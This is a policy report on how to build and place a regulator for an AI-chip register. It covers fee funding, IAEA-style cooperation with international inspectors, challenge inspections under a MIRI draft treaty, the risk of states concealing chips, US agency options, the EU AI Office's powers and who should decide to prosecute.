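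The manufacturer should pay the fee when it makes the chip, because charging owners when they register would give them another reason not to register. Fee income would drop in a year of weak chip sales while the number of chips to inspect stayed the same, so the regulator would need a reserve. Most of the money would come, directly or through chip prices, from five cloud and internet companies, which might expect a say in how the regulator spends it. Congress can limit their influence by setting the fee in law.

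Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Mondaq quotes him as saying that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

Penalties from BIS cases vary widely from year to year because a single settlement can make up most of the total. Civil and criminal penalties came to $16 million in 2024, less than a fifth of the $86 million enforcement budget for fiscal 2024, and $324 million in 2025, nearly four times that budget. The Cadence settlement accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and the Applied Materials settlement for $252 million of the roughly $258 million in the first half of fiscal 2026.

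A chip regulator should not keep the fines it collects. In the US, fines normally go to the Treasury unless Congress decides otherwise, and no agency can plan salaries around one large settlement a year. Keeping the money would also give the regulator a reason to fine a cloud company for 5,000 mistyped postcodes and neglect a shell company with no assets, and its income would fall as companies became more honest. It would be better to fund the register and routine inspections from the fee on new chips, and investigators and lawyers from taxes, so that nobody who decides whether to bring a case depends on its outcome or on the companies involved.

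## Working with international inspectors

Independent funding can protect a regulator from pressure by the companies it inspects, but not from pressure by its own government. This matters under a treaty because other governments also have to rely on the regulator's work. International inspectors check the state's compliance largely through the regulator's records, staff and powers of entry.

The IAEA has worked with national bodies in this way since the 1970s. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept "safeguards", which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to an article by the IAEA, the committee that designed the safeguards agreements in 1970 wanted the international checks to build on the work of a national organisation in each state. Each state therefore keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the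 IAEA verifies them with its own measurements.

A state with a good regulator can expect lighter inspection. When the IAEA decides how often to visit a plant, it has to consider how well the national accounting system works and whether the plant's operator is independent of that system. A chip treaty could copy this rule, which would give governments a reason to pay for a competent regulator. But the rule also rewards a dishonest state whose regulator only looks competent, so the inspectorate should always do some checks of its own.

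### One inspection from declaration to resolution

Suppose that a chip treaty follows the IAEA's procedures and that a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips.

The regulator collects the company's inventory, checks it and sends it to the inspectorate. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state's first report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the state then reports changes monthly. It must also supply the design of each plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) advises states to start discussing new plants long before construction begins, because adding cameras and cables afterwards is expensive. For each site, the state and the IAEA also negotiate an attachment to the agreement that covers details such as reports, cameras and the number of visits. A data centre's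 attachment could settle in advance which rooms inspectors may enter.

A state can object to individual IAEA inspectors. The IAEA proposes names, and the state has 30 days to reply, though most states accept by not replying. If a state keeps rejecting proposed inspectors, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

Before a routine inspection, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. It can also make some visits without notice. The regulator confirms receipt of the notice, alerts the company, and arranges passes and escorts. Even these simple steps can go wrong. In one country, the IAEA sent its 24-hour notice for a closed power station late in the day, after the staff had gone home. The two sides agreed that future notices for such places would come early in the day. Several national authorities have rehearsed visits with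 mock inspections, and one plant operator asks for inspectors' shoe and head sizes in advance.

The state may send its own officials with the inspectors, provided they don't delay or impede the inspectors' work. IAEA inspectors may not operate the plant themselves. If they need a sample of nuclear material, they ask the operator to take it while they watch. At the data centre, the inspectors would pick 300 chips at random, and a company technician would have each chip sign a fresh number while the inspectors and the regulator's officials watched. The regulator should keep its own copy of the replies. Some nuclear authorities keep or test their own samples, and the IAEA guide mentions a case in which the national result helped to resolve a problem with the agency's result.

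Suppose six of the 300 chips aren't where the register lists them. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 400 misplaced chips on the whole site, although the true number could plausibly be between 150 and 860. The inspectorate sends the regulator the six serial numbers and asks for an explanation.

The regulator does most of the work from here, because an international inspector can't issue a subpoena or charge anyone with a crime. The regulator orders a full count, which shows that 410 chips are not where the register lists them. The company moved 360 of them to another hall without updating their entries, and the other 50 are missing. The inspectorate should test some of the 360 itself before it accepts the explanation. The regulator investigates the missing 50 under domestic law and reports its findings to the inspectorate, which keeps the case open until then.

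If a state's explanation is inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection of places that routine inspections don't cover. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board can demand access and report the state to the UN Security Council. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The inspectors had found a real discrepancy but could not force North Korea to resolve it, and the country later built nuclear weapons.

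Chips move more often than most nuclear material, so a visit once or twice a year would miss a lot. The IAEA's method for busy plants is to have the operator send near-real-time records to a secure electronic mailbox and leave material in place for an agreed period, during which an inspector may arrive to check it. A data centre could likewise announce every outgoing shipment and hold the chips for 48 hours. At 5% annual interest, the delay would cost about $11 for a $40,000 chip.

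### Access that protects secrets

Companies and armed forces will have legitimate reasons to hide some things from foreign inspectors. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards do, therefore provides for "managed access". A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, security, or information that would help someone build a weapon, but the restrictions must not stop inspectors from doing their work. At one site, security staff escorted the inspectors, helped them take photographs that avoided sensitive objects, and reviewed the pictures afterwards.

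The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectorate in The Hague, sets more specific rules. A state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. It may also limit how many buildings they enter, but the inspectors choose which ones.

These rules would suit data centres well, because inspectors can count chips without seeing what the chips are computing. The company could switch off screens, cover network equipment and take customers' names off the racks. The inspectors would still pick the racks and receive the signed replies. Scher and Thiergart point out that remote location checks might reveal even less.

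Closed rooms are harder to inspect. Suppose the armed forces declare 400 H100s in a locked cage and refuse to open it. The chips and their servers would draw about half a megawatt, so inspectors could measure the power going into the cage. If the cage draws five megawatts, either the declaration is incomplete or the cage contains a lot of other equipment, and the state should have to show which. A measurement of half a megawatt would rule out thousands of hidden chips running at full power, but not chips that someone had switched off for the day.

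Companies will also care about who receives the inspectors' findings. The IAEA must not pass what it learns about a plant to other states, apart from limited reporting to its Board. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including registers and inspection results, because neither power would trust a body that could keep information from it. A South Korean cloud company would have to accept that both governments could see its inventory. Under the draft, inspectors on challenge inspections must pass on only what is pertinent, but this protects companies little if the technical body can't withhold anything it receives. A compromise would be to give both governments every discrepancy and a random sample of the raw records, and to keep the rest at the site.

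### When a private site refuses entry

A treaty gives international inspectors rights against a state, but the sites they inspect usually belong to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to designate a national authority as the contact for the inspectorate and other members, and to pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty.

Under the US implementing act of 1998, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason. If the owner refuses, officials can get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, which another state has requested because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty, set in the original act at up to $25,000 a day. Someone who does so knowingly can also go to prison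 for up to a year.

A daily fine of $25,000 would do little to deter a company hiding $200 million worth of chips. The warrant is more important because it lets officials enter without the owner's cooperation. But the criminal warrant could be a serious problem for a chip treaty, because the suspicion may come from a foreign intelligence service that won't reveal its source, and a US judge may not accept an unexplained accusation as probable cause. A treaty can't order the judge to accept it, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties don't override constitutional rights. The regulator would need its own evidence, such as electricity records or a missing delivery, and a judge available at short notice.

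The United States kept two exceptions for itself under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and the Senate approved the convention on the condition that no samples would leave the country for analysis. If a chip treaty had the same exceptions, China would probably insist on them too, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the sites that most worried the other.

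### Euratom and its British replacement

The European Commission has its own inspectors, who check nuclear companies in the European Union directly. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gives them access at all times to the places, data and people that deal with nuclear material. If someone refuses them access, the Commission can get an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, or issue one itself in urgent cases. It can punish a company with anything from a warning to the withdrawal of its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The Court upheld the decision in 1993.

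A regional inspectorate is harder for any one government to control, because its staff don't answer to that government. It can also check both the seller and the buyer when a sale crosses a border between member states. Malaysia and Singapore would benefit from that, since chips often pass through both. But it adds another layer of inspectors. The European Commission (1979) described its working rules with the IAEA as "delicate compromises" reached after long and difficult discussions. In 1992 the two inspectorates agreed to share equipment and stop duplicating each other's work.

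Britain had to replace Euratom's inspectors when it left the organisation. It gave notice in March 2017 and planned to leave two years later. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already supervised safety and security at the same sites, took on the job. In autumn 2017 an ONR official told a parliamentary committee that the office would not be able to match Euratom's standards on the first day. The ONR aimed to meet Britain's international obligations first and then improve.

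Parliament passed a safeguards law in 2018, and the government signed new agreements with the IAEA in June of that year. ONR had to recruit and train inspectors and build a new accounting system. Britain also took over Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country and agreed to pay for it. The delays to Brexit and the transition period afterwards gave ONR until the end of 2020 to take over, 45 months after the notice to leave instead of 24.

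ONR started with known sites, decades of accounts and a staff that understood nuclear plants. A chip regulator would have none of these, yet the MIRI draft gives states only 120 days to submit their first register. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start tracking large clusters before the agreement takes effect. Judging by the British case, the regulators should probably exist a few years before it takes effect.

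### The MIRI draft's inspection rules

In the MIRI draft, states monitor one another's work, and the technical body coordinates them. Foreign inspectors may accompany domestic authorities during site inspections and chip moves. The state must give the inspectors timely access to data centres, transport hubs and records. The draft suggests that a covered cluster could count as accessible if, for example, a team can reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

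Inspectors must also have the chance to observe each transfer. Nuclear agreements similarly require about two weeks' notice of large exports, but the IAEA may not delay a shipment. The MIRI draft goes further and forbids a transfer until the technical body approves it. If US data centres received five million new chips a year in batches of 500, they would take 10,000 deliveries, or about 27 a day. Inspectors could watch only a sample, and the regulator would have to document the rest.

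Any member may request a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus. The inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

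The consensus rule is a serious flaw, because it lets China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

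A veto would arouse suspicion, and the other power could respond with sanctions or, under the draft, eventually with sabotage or force. But an innocent state may also veto an inspection to protect military secrets, so the other power would have to decide whether to escalate without knowing what was in the building. A better rule would let every request go ahead unless most members outside the dispute objected, which would require a larger council.

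Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention appear never to have requested a challenge inspection, even though the convention's rules make one hard to block. A request is a public accusation, may expose an intelligence source, and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The nuclear arms treaty New START avoided this problem by letting the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. A chip treaty could likewise treat its 20 inspections as a quota that each side is expected to use.

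*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also uses the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for controlling computing power. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. According to NTI (2021), the US version of the Additional Protocol covers only civilian sites, excludes activities with direct national security significance, and lets the United States decide when to manage access. It is meant to help the IAEA develop better tools for use elsewhere, not to catch the United States cheating. Under a chip treaty, inspectors would have to check whether the two greatest powers were cheating, so New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better precedents.

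Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join a treaty alongside China. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for chips.

### When the state helps to hide chips

So far this report has assumed that the regulator is honest. Scher and Thiergart assume that the most dangerous attempts to evade a treaty will come from well-resourced states. Such a state could order its regulator to leave a military cluster of 5,000 chips off the register. The regulator could then warn the site before a visit, send escorts to steer inspectors away, delay a warrant, or falsely certify the chips as scrapped.

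In that case, a clean report from the regulator is worth almost nothing. Suppose that other governments think there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding a cluster. An honest regulator in a compliant state would report no serious discrepancy 95% of the time, and a regulator that was covering for the state would always do so. After a clean report, the chance that the state is cheating is

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

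so the report has changed practically nothing. Now suppose that foreign satellites would spot the cluster half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

A fairly poor check that the state can't influence is therefore worth more than an excellent one that it controls.

The regulator's records are still useful even if they are false, because a detailed false declaration gives inspectors more to check than no declaration would. If the regulator declares that 5,000 particular chips went to a certain recycling plant in March, inspectors can ask for the plant's destruction records and look for the same serial numbers elsewhere. The officials who prepare the false papers also become possible witnesses.

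The IAEA learned from Iraq that checking a state's accounts of its declared nuclear material may not reveal a secret programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere.

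The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it declare far more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can look for signs of undeclared work. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the agency can visit any location it specifies with at least 24 hours' notice, or sometimes as little as two hours' notice at declared nuclear sites.

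Twenty-four hours gives a state plenty of time to remove hidden chips, which don't leave the lasting traces that uranium does. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. A thousand H100s in 125 servers weigh about 16 tonnes and fit in one large lorry. Once they are gone, inspectors may find only empty racks, cooling equipment and a power supply too large for the building's stated purpose. The draft's right to watch the exits during those 24 hours is therefore as important as the inspection, and it works only if foreign officials can reach the site within an hour or two. Otherwise the state could start loading the chips as soon as the Council voted, or earlier, since it may have a vote itself.

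The draft's procedure could also take longer than the violation. A state with a concern can first ask for clarification, which the accused state has five days to give. With another 24 hours for access, inspectors would arrive after six days at the earliest. On MIRI's assumptions, 2,000 H100s can reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just under six days. A government with good evidence should skip the clarification and request an inspection at once.

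Inspections also need a target. If a state had one secret cluster in any of 200 suitable buildings, 20 random inspections a year would have only a 10% chance of finding it. Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on intelligence and rate several sources for checking a state from outside:

| Evidence | Cluster sizes for which they rate it "very useful" | How the state could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
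| Supply-chain tracking | 16 H100-equivalents and above | Make its own chips or buy through front companies |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | Use an existing factory, or spread the chips over many sites |
| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 and above | Place the chips beside another heavy user of power |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 10,000 | Use officials instead of dealers |
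| Whistleblowers | 16 and above | Threaten employees or their families |

The rating for supply-chain tracking seems too generous. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might see only limited samples of sales data, which would rarely reveal a cluster of 16. The records may also belong to companies in the suspected state, such as Huawei in China or Nvidia in the United States. Inspectors could compare US declarations of Nvidia chips with the number of processors that left the factories in Taiwan. Checking Huawei's chips would require inspectors inside Chinese factories, which is why the draft also calls for monitoring of chip production.

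Whistleblowers are more promising, because even a secret cluster needs technicians, electricians and drivers. The draft offers them asylum, safe passage and protection for their families, and lets them report directly to the technical body rather than through the regulator they may be accusing. Interviews are less reliable. Scher and colleagues rate them only "somewhat useful" internationally, and the draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the conversation, which would deter most people from describing a secret project.

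Attestation doesn't solve the problem either, because a state might order a domestic manufacturer to hand over the chips' keys, and a hidden chip can stay offline.

### Export-control visits and the US-China talks

BIS makes its visits abroad with the host government's consent, not under an inspection treaty. It needs that consent because US law doesn't give American officials the right to enter a building in Malaysia or China. The visits are also one-way, since Chinese officials have no matching right to count chips in the United States.

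BIS puts pressure on host governments by threatening their companies' supplies. In October 2022 it announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Entity List, which can cut off most American technology. This threat can persuade a government that wants American chips, but it has little effect on one that makes its own.

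Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspection methods developed for export control could later help to monitor an international agreement. The equipment and procedures could probably be reused, but the findings would be less persuasive because BIS works for one of the parties. A treaty inspectorate would have to repeat the checks with a team that both sides accept.

The United States and China are still far from such an arrangement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account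 called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

Neither meeting appears to have produced an agreement on inspections. In the staged plan that accompanies the MIRI draft, the two governments would begin with joint declarations and limited information sharing, which is roughly where the talks are now. They would then tell each other confidentially every year where their most important AI systems run and how large those data centres are. They would not start testing verification on each other's chips until the third stage.

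## Where the regulator should sit in government

A government that wants an accurate chip register has to decide which body will keep it. Four US senators faced a similar choice in April 2024, when they published a framework for overseeing the most advanced AI models. Under it, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have reported to an "oversight entity". The senators listed four candidates for the job: a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

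The main options for regulating a chip register are the export-control agency, a broader AI regulator, a technical inspectorate like those that check nuclear material, and a separate registrar that keeps the records and refers suspicious cases to others. The choice depends on each body's legal powers, its knowledge of the hardware, its independence from companies and politicians, any conflicts with its other duties, and its access to intelligence and customs data.

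### The case for each home

BIS, the US export-control agency, already does part of the regulator's work. It has agents who investigate smuggling, officers abroad who check buyers, and records of licensed exports. It could also start soon because, as Convergence Analysis noted, a president can order it to set up a register without Congress. But the next president can cancel such an order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty. Malaysia may place its regulator in a similar agency. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

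A wider AI regulator would know more about what the chips are used for, and could compare the register with what developers report about their models. Suppose a developer reports a 90-day training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in that time, so the run needed roughly 16,000 of them. If the register lists only 9,000 H100s that the developer owns or rents, the regulator has found a discrepancy that inspectors would not have found by counting racks. The 2024 proposal for an international register also suggests that the chip regulator could be part of a wider AI regulator.

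Two US proposals of 2024 took this approach. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would have created an agency to license the most advanced AI systems and receive reports from traders in high-performance AI chips. Congress never took it up. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Sellers of advanced chips and owners of large data centres would have had to check their customers and report to that office. The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

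A technical inspectorate would only count chips, test them and explain any discrepancies. It could hire people for those skills, and under a treaty it would be the natural partner for international inspectors. In the United States, the obvious place for it is the Energy Department, because the department's national laboratories run large GPU clusters and many of its staff have security clearances. But without a treaty or a strict domestic law, an inspectorate might struggle to justify its budget.

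A separate registrar would be the smallest of the four bodies and probably the quickest to set up by law. It would keep accounts, query odd entries and pass suspicious cases to BIS or the police. Companies might be more open with an office that can't punish them, and every other agency could use its records on equal terms.

On the evidence below, the four options compare roughly as follows in the United States:

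| Test | Export-control agency | AI regulator | Technical inspectorate | Separate registrar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Strong over exports, weak over chips at home | Needs a new law | Needs a new law | Needs a new law, but a simpler one |
| Technical skill | Good on shipments, few chip engineers | Good on models, less so on hardware | Best, once it has hired | Good on data only |
| Independence | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
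| Conflict of missions | Serious | Some | Little | Least |
| Intelligence and customs data | Best | Poor unless the law provides access | Fair, if staff have clearances | Poor unless the law provides access |

### When one body promotes and polices

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics argued that it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and development to a different agency. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had inherited many of the AEC's staff. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, until after the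 Fukushima disaster of 2011.

BIS is in a better position than the Atomic Energy Commission was, because its main job is to restrict trade. But its parent department also runs a programme to sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad. BIS itself investigates imports under Section 232, the law behind many of Trump's tariffs. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had launched more than a dozen such investigations, and listed semiconductors among the products now facing tariffs. A chipmaker could therefore be negotiating over tariffs with the same agency that was inspecting its customers.

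Licensing creates another conflict of interest. If the register showed that 5,000 licensed chips were missing from a data centre in Malaysia, it would also show that BIS had approved a bad export, so BIS would have a reason to treat the gap as a paperwork error.

Trade diplomacy can also override enforcement. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as a concession to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025). A president could have good reasons for such a deal, but if BIS ran the register, it could likewise suspend inspections as part of a future trade deal.

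### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with some 50,000 uncatalogued chips, became a public test of BIS's independence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List but could not because "Commerce has the pen", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. An interagency committee can formally add a company by majority vote, but it seems that Commerce, which runs the process, could choose not to act.

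Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post article. Former officials go further in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, alleging that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. These accounts come from a rival cabinet member and former officials, so they may be one-sided. A person familiar with BIS's investigation also denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

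The November rule on remote access to chips is firmer evidence of trouble, because BIS said in its own announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A former Commerce under secretary told the South China Morning Post that it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way. Other departments evidently don't trust BIS to act alone if they have to write its most important chip rule.

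Putting the regulator elsewhere in government would not automatically make it safer, because an AI regulator or an inspectorate would also answer to the president. Fixed terms are supposed to protect the NRC's commissioners, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025. Even a registrar can lose most of its register. A 2021 law required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which cut the number that had to report from more than 30 million to about 12,000.

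Stopping any single department from blocking a case would help more. The law could let the Treasury, the Pentagon or the Justice Department require the regulator to open an investigation and report the result by a deadline. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly want to speed up decisions on the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Their bill would reform the existing system instead of moving it. Such a reform is easier to pass than a new agency, but it doesn't resolve the tariff and licensing conflicts.

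### What the EU AI Office may inspect

The EU already has a wider AI regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

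Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider may have to give evaluators access to its source code, its model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

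Amendments adopted in July 2026 added a second set of powers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and banks. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it first. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

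None of these powers lets the AI Office regulate chips. The duties fall on companies that provide or use models and AI systems. Evaluators who get access to the hosting infrastructure may see the chips behind one model, but a company that owns 50,000 chips and rents them to others does not have to declare them to the AI Office. The AI Office may use what it collects under the amended articles on premises inspections only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its officials noticed 2,000 undeclared chips during a visit, they could not simply pass the serial numbers to a chip regulator. The EU would need a new law to give the AI Office a chip register.

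It would also need more people, with different skills. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports them (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Someone who can test whether a model helps to make a biological weapon may not know how to spot a replica server. In a small office, an urgent problem with a model would tend to take priority over a routine count of chips.

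The AI Office has no exports to promote, but it also faces political pressure, including from abroad. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the large chip owners in Europe are American, so a European chip regulator should expect the same pressure.

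### Getting the data and keeping it together

BIS's greatest advantage is its access to licence applications, export filings and intelligence reports, which help to find missing entries. A new body would depend on other agencies to share this data, and they might not. GAO found that BIS didn't give ready access to all the relevant information on licence applications even to the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which have to review them. The information is spread over several classified and unclassified systems. GAO recommended that BIS fix this, and Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 Commerce told GAO that it planned no further response to the recommendations.

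A law that puts the register anywhere else should therefore give the regulator a direct right to query customs and export records, rather than rely on a promise of cooperation. It should also require BIS to say, within a few days, whether a given serial number appears in a licence or an investigation.

Splitting the register among several bodies would be worse than putting it in a single imperfect one. Britain splits the reporting of serious disruptions to essential services, including cyber-attacks, by sector. Hospitals, for example, report to health authorities, and railways to the transport department. Ali and Hicks (2026) had to make 22 freedom-of-information requests for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* to find out how many cyber incidents these bodies had heard about in 2024.

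Ali and Hicks found 103 reports, of which 30 concerned cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks conclude that around two-thirds of the incidents known to the centre may be missing from the sector reports, but say the cause of the gap is unclear. The centre covers organisations that have no duty to report, and the two periods differ by four months. However, five of the 30 reports came from one supplier's data breach, which affected several Scottish health boards, so the reports covered fewer than 30 separate incidents.

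The authorities differ in what they count as an incident. In England, one of the health department's thresholds is more than 50 patients put at risk of harm, while one of the Information Commissioner's is 750,000 lost user-hours. Some authorities refused to describe the attacks, and the health department didn't know how the attackers had got in. The government has since proposed that companies send each report to GCHQ and their sector's authority at the same time.

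Splitting the chip register between the Pentagon for military chips, the Energy Department for laboratories and BIS for exports would cause similar problems. A cloud company that rents chips to all three might be registered three times or not at all. Different agencies can inspect, but they should all use one register with one definition of a covered cluster.

### A workable arrangement

If the register exists only to enforce export controls, BIS should keep it. Another agency would need years to build the powers and contacts that BIS has now, and most of the relevant chips are abroad. Congress would still have to limit the trade department's control over individual cases.

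A technical inspectorate is the better choice for a register that also covers domestic chips or supports a treaty, and it should keep the register. A registrar without inspectors would record what companies told it, as Companies House did for years, and would have to persuade a busier agency to look into each suspicious entry. The inspectorate should be separate from the Energy Department, even if it borrows that department's engineers, because the department owns large numbers of AI chips and has offered its land for AI data centres. BIS would keep its export cases and have full access to the register.

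Setting up such a body could take several years, judging by how long Britain took to set up its nuclear inspectorate. Meanwhile, BIS could collect manufacturers' serial numbers and sales records, which the new body will need whatever its final form. If Congress later creates a general AI regulator, the inspectorate could join it as a division with its own budget, so that its staff aren't diverted to model evaluations.

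### Who decides whether to prosecute

The 2024 proposal would have the national regulator prosecute offences as well as investigate them. Many governments separate the decision to prosecute from the investigation, because investigators who have spent a year on a case tend to believe in it. Since 1986, a separate service in England and Wales has made the decision to prosecute in most prosecutions that follow police investigations.

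The British Post Office shows what can go wrong without that separation. Its computer system, Horizon, recorded how much money each branch should have. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office investigated the person who ran the branch and often prosecuted them itself. But Horizon was faulty. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures, and the Post Office had brought around 700 of those cases. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024. A chip regulator that prosecuted people over gaps in its own register would be in much the same position, and just as reluctant to admit that the register was wrong.

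A prosecutor outside the regulator should therefore decide whether to prosecute, and should first ask whether anyone has tested the register's data. In the United States that means the Justice Department, which already handles BIS's criminal cases. Transferring a case takes time. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, which was still investigating in November 2026, according to Associated Press. Nobody outside the two agencies can tell how much of that time the transfer took. A few prosecutors who specialise in chip cases could join an investigation early, as long as they answer to the Justice Department, not the regulator. If they decline a case, they should give written reasons so that the regulator can still propose a civil fine.

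Civil fines need less separation. US agencies that hold formal hearings generally may not let staff who investigated a company help decide its case. The EU AI Office both investigates and fines, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Office imposes over AI systems under its sole supervision.

### States and the centre

In a federal country, the states may also want to regulate chip registers. They often have better local knowledge, because they or their cities issue building permits and regulate the utilities that supply data centres. But chips can move from Ohio to Texas in two days. If each state had its own register, every such move would have to be recorded as a removal in one and an arrival in the other, and a chip could be missing from both until the paperwork was processed.

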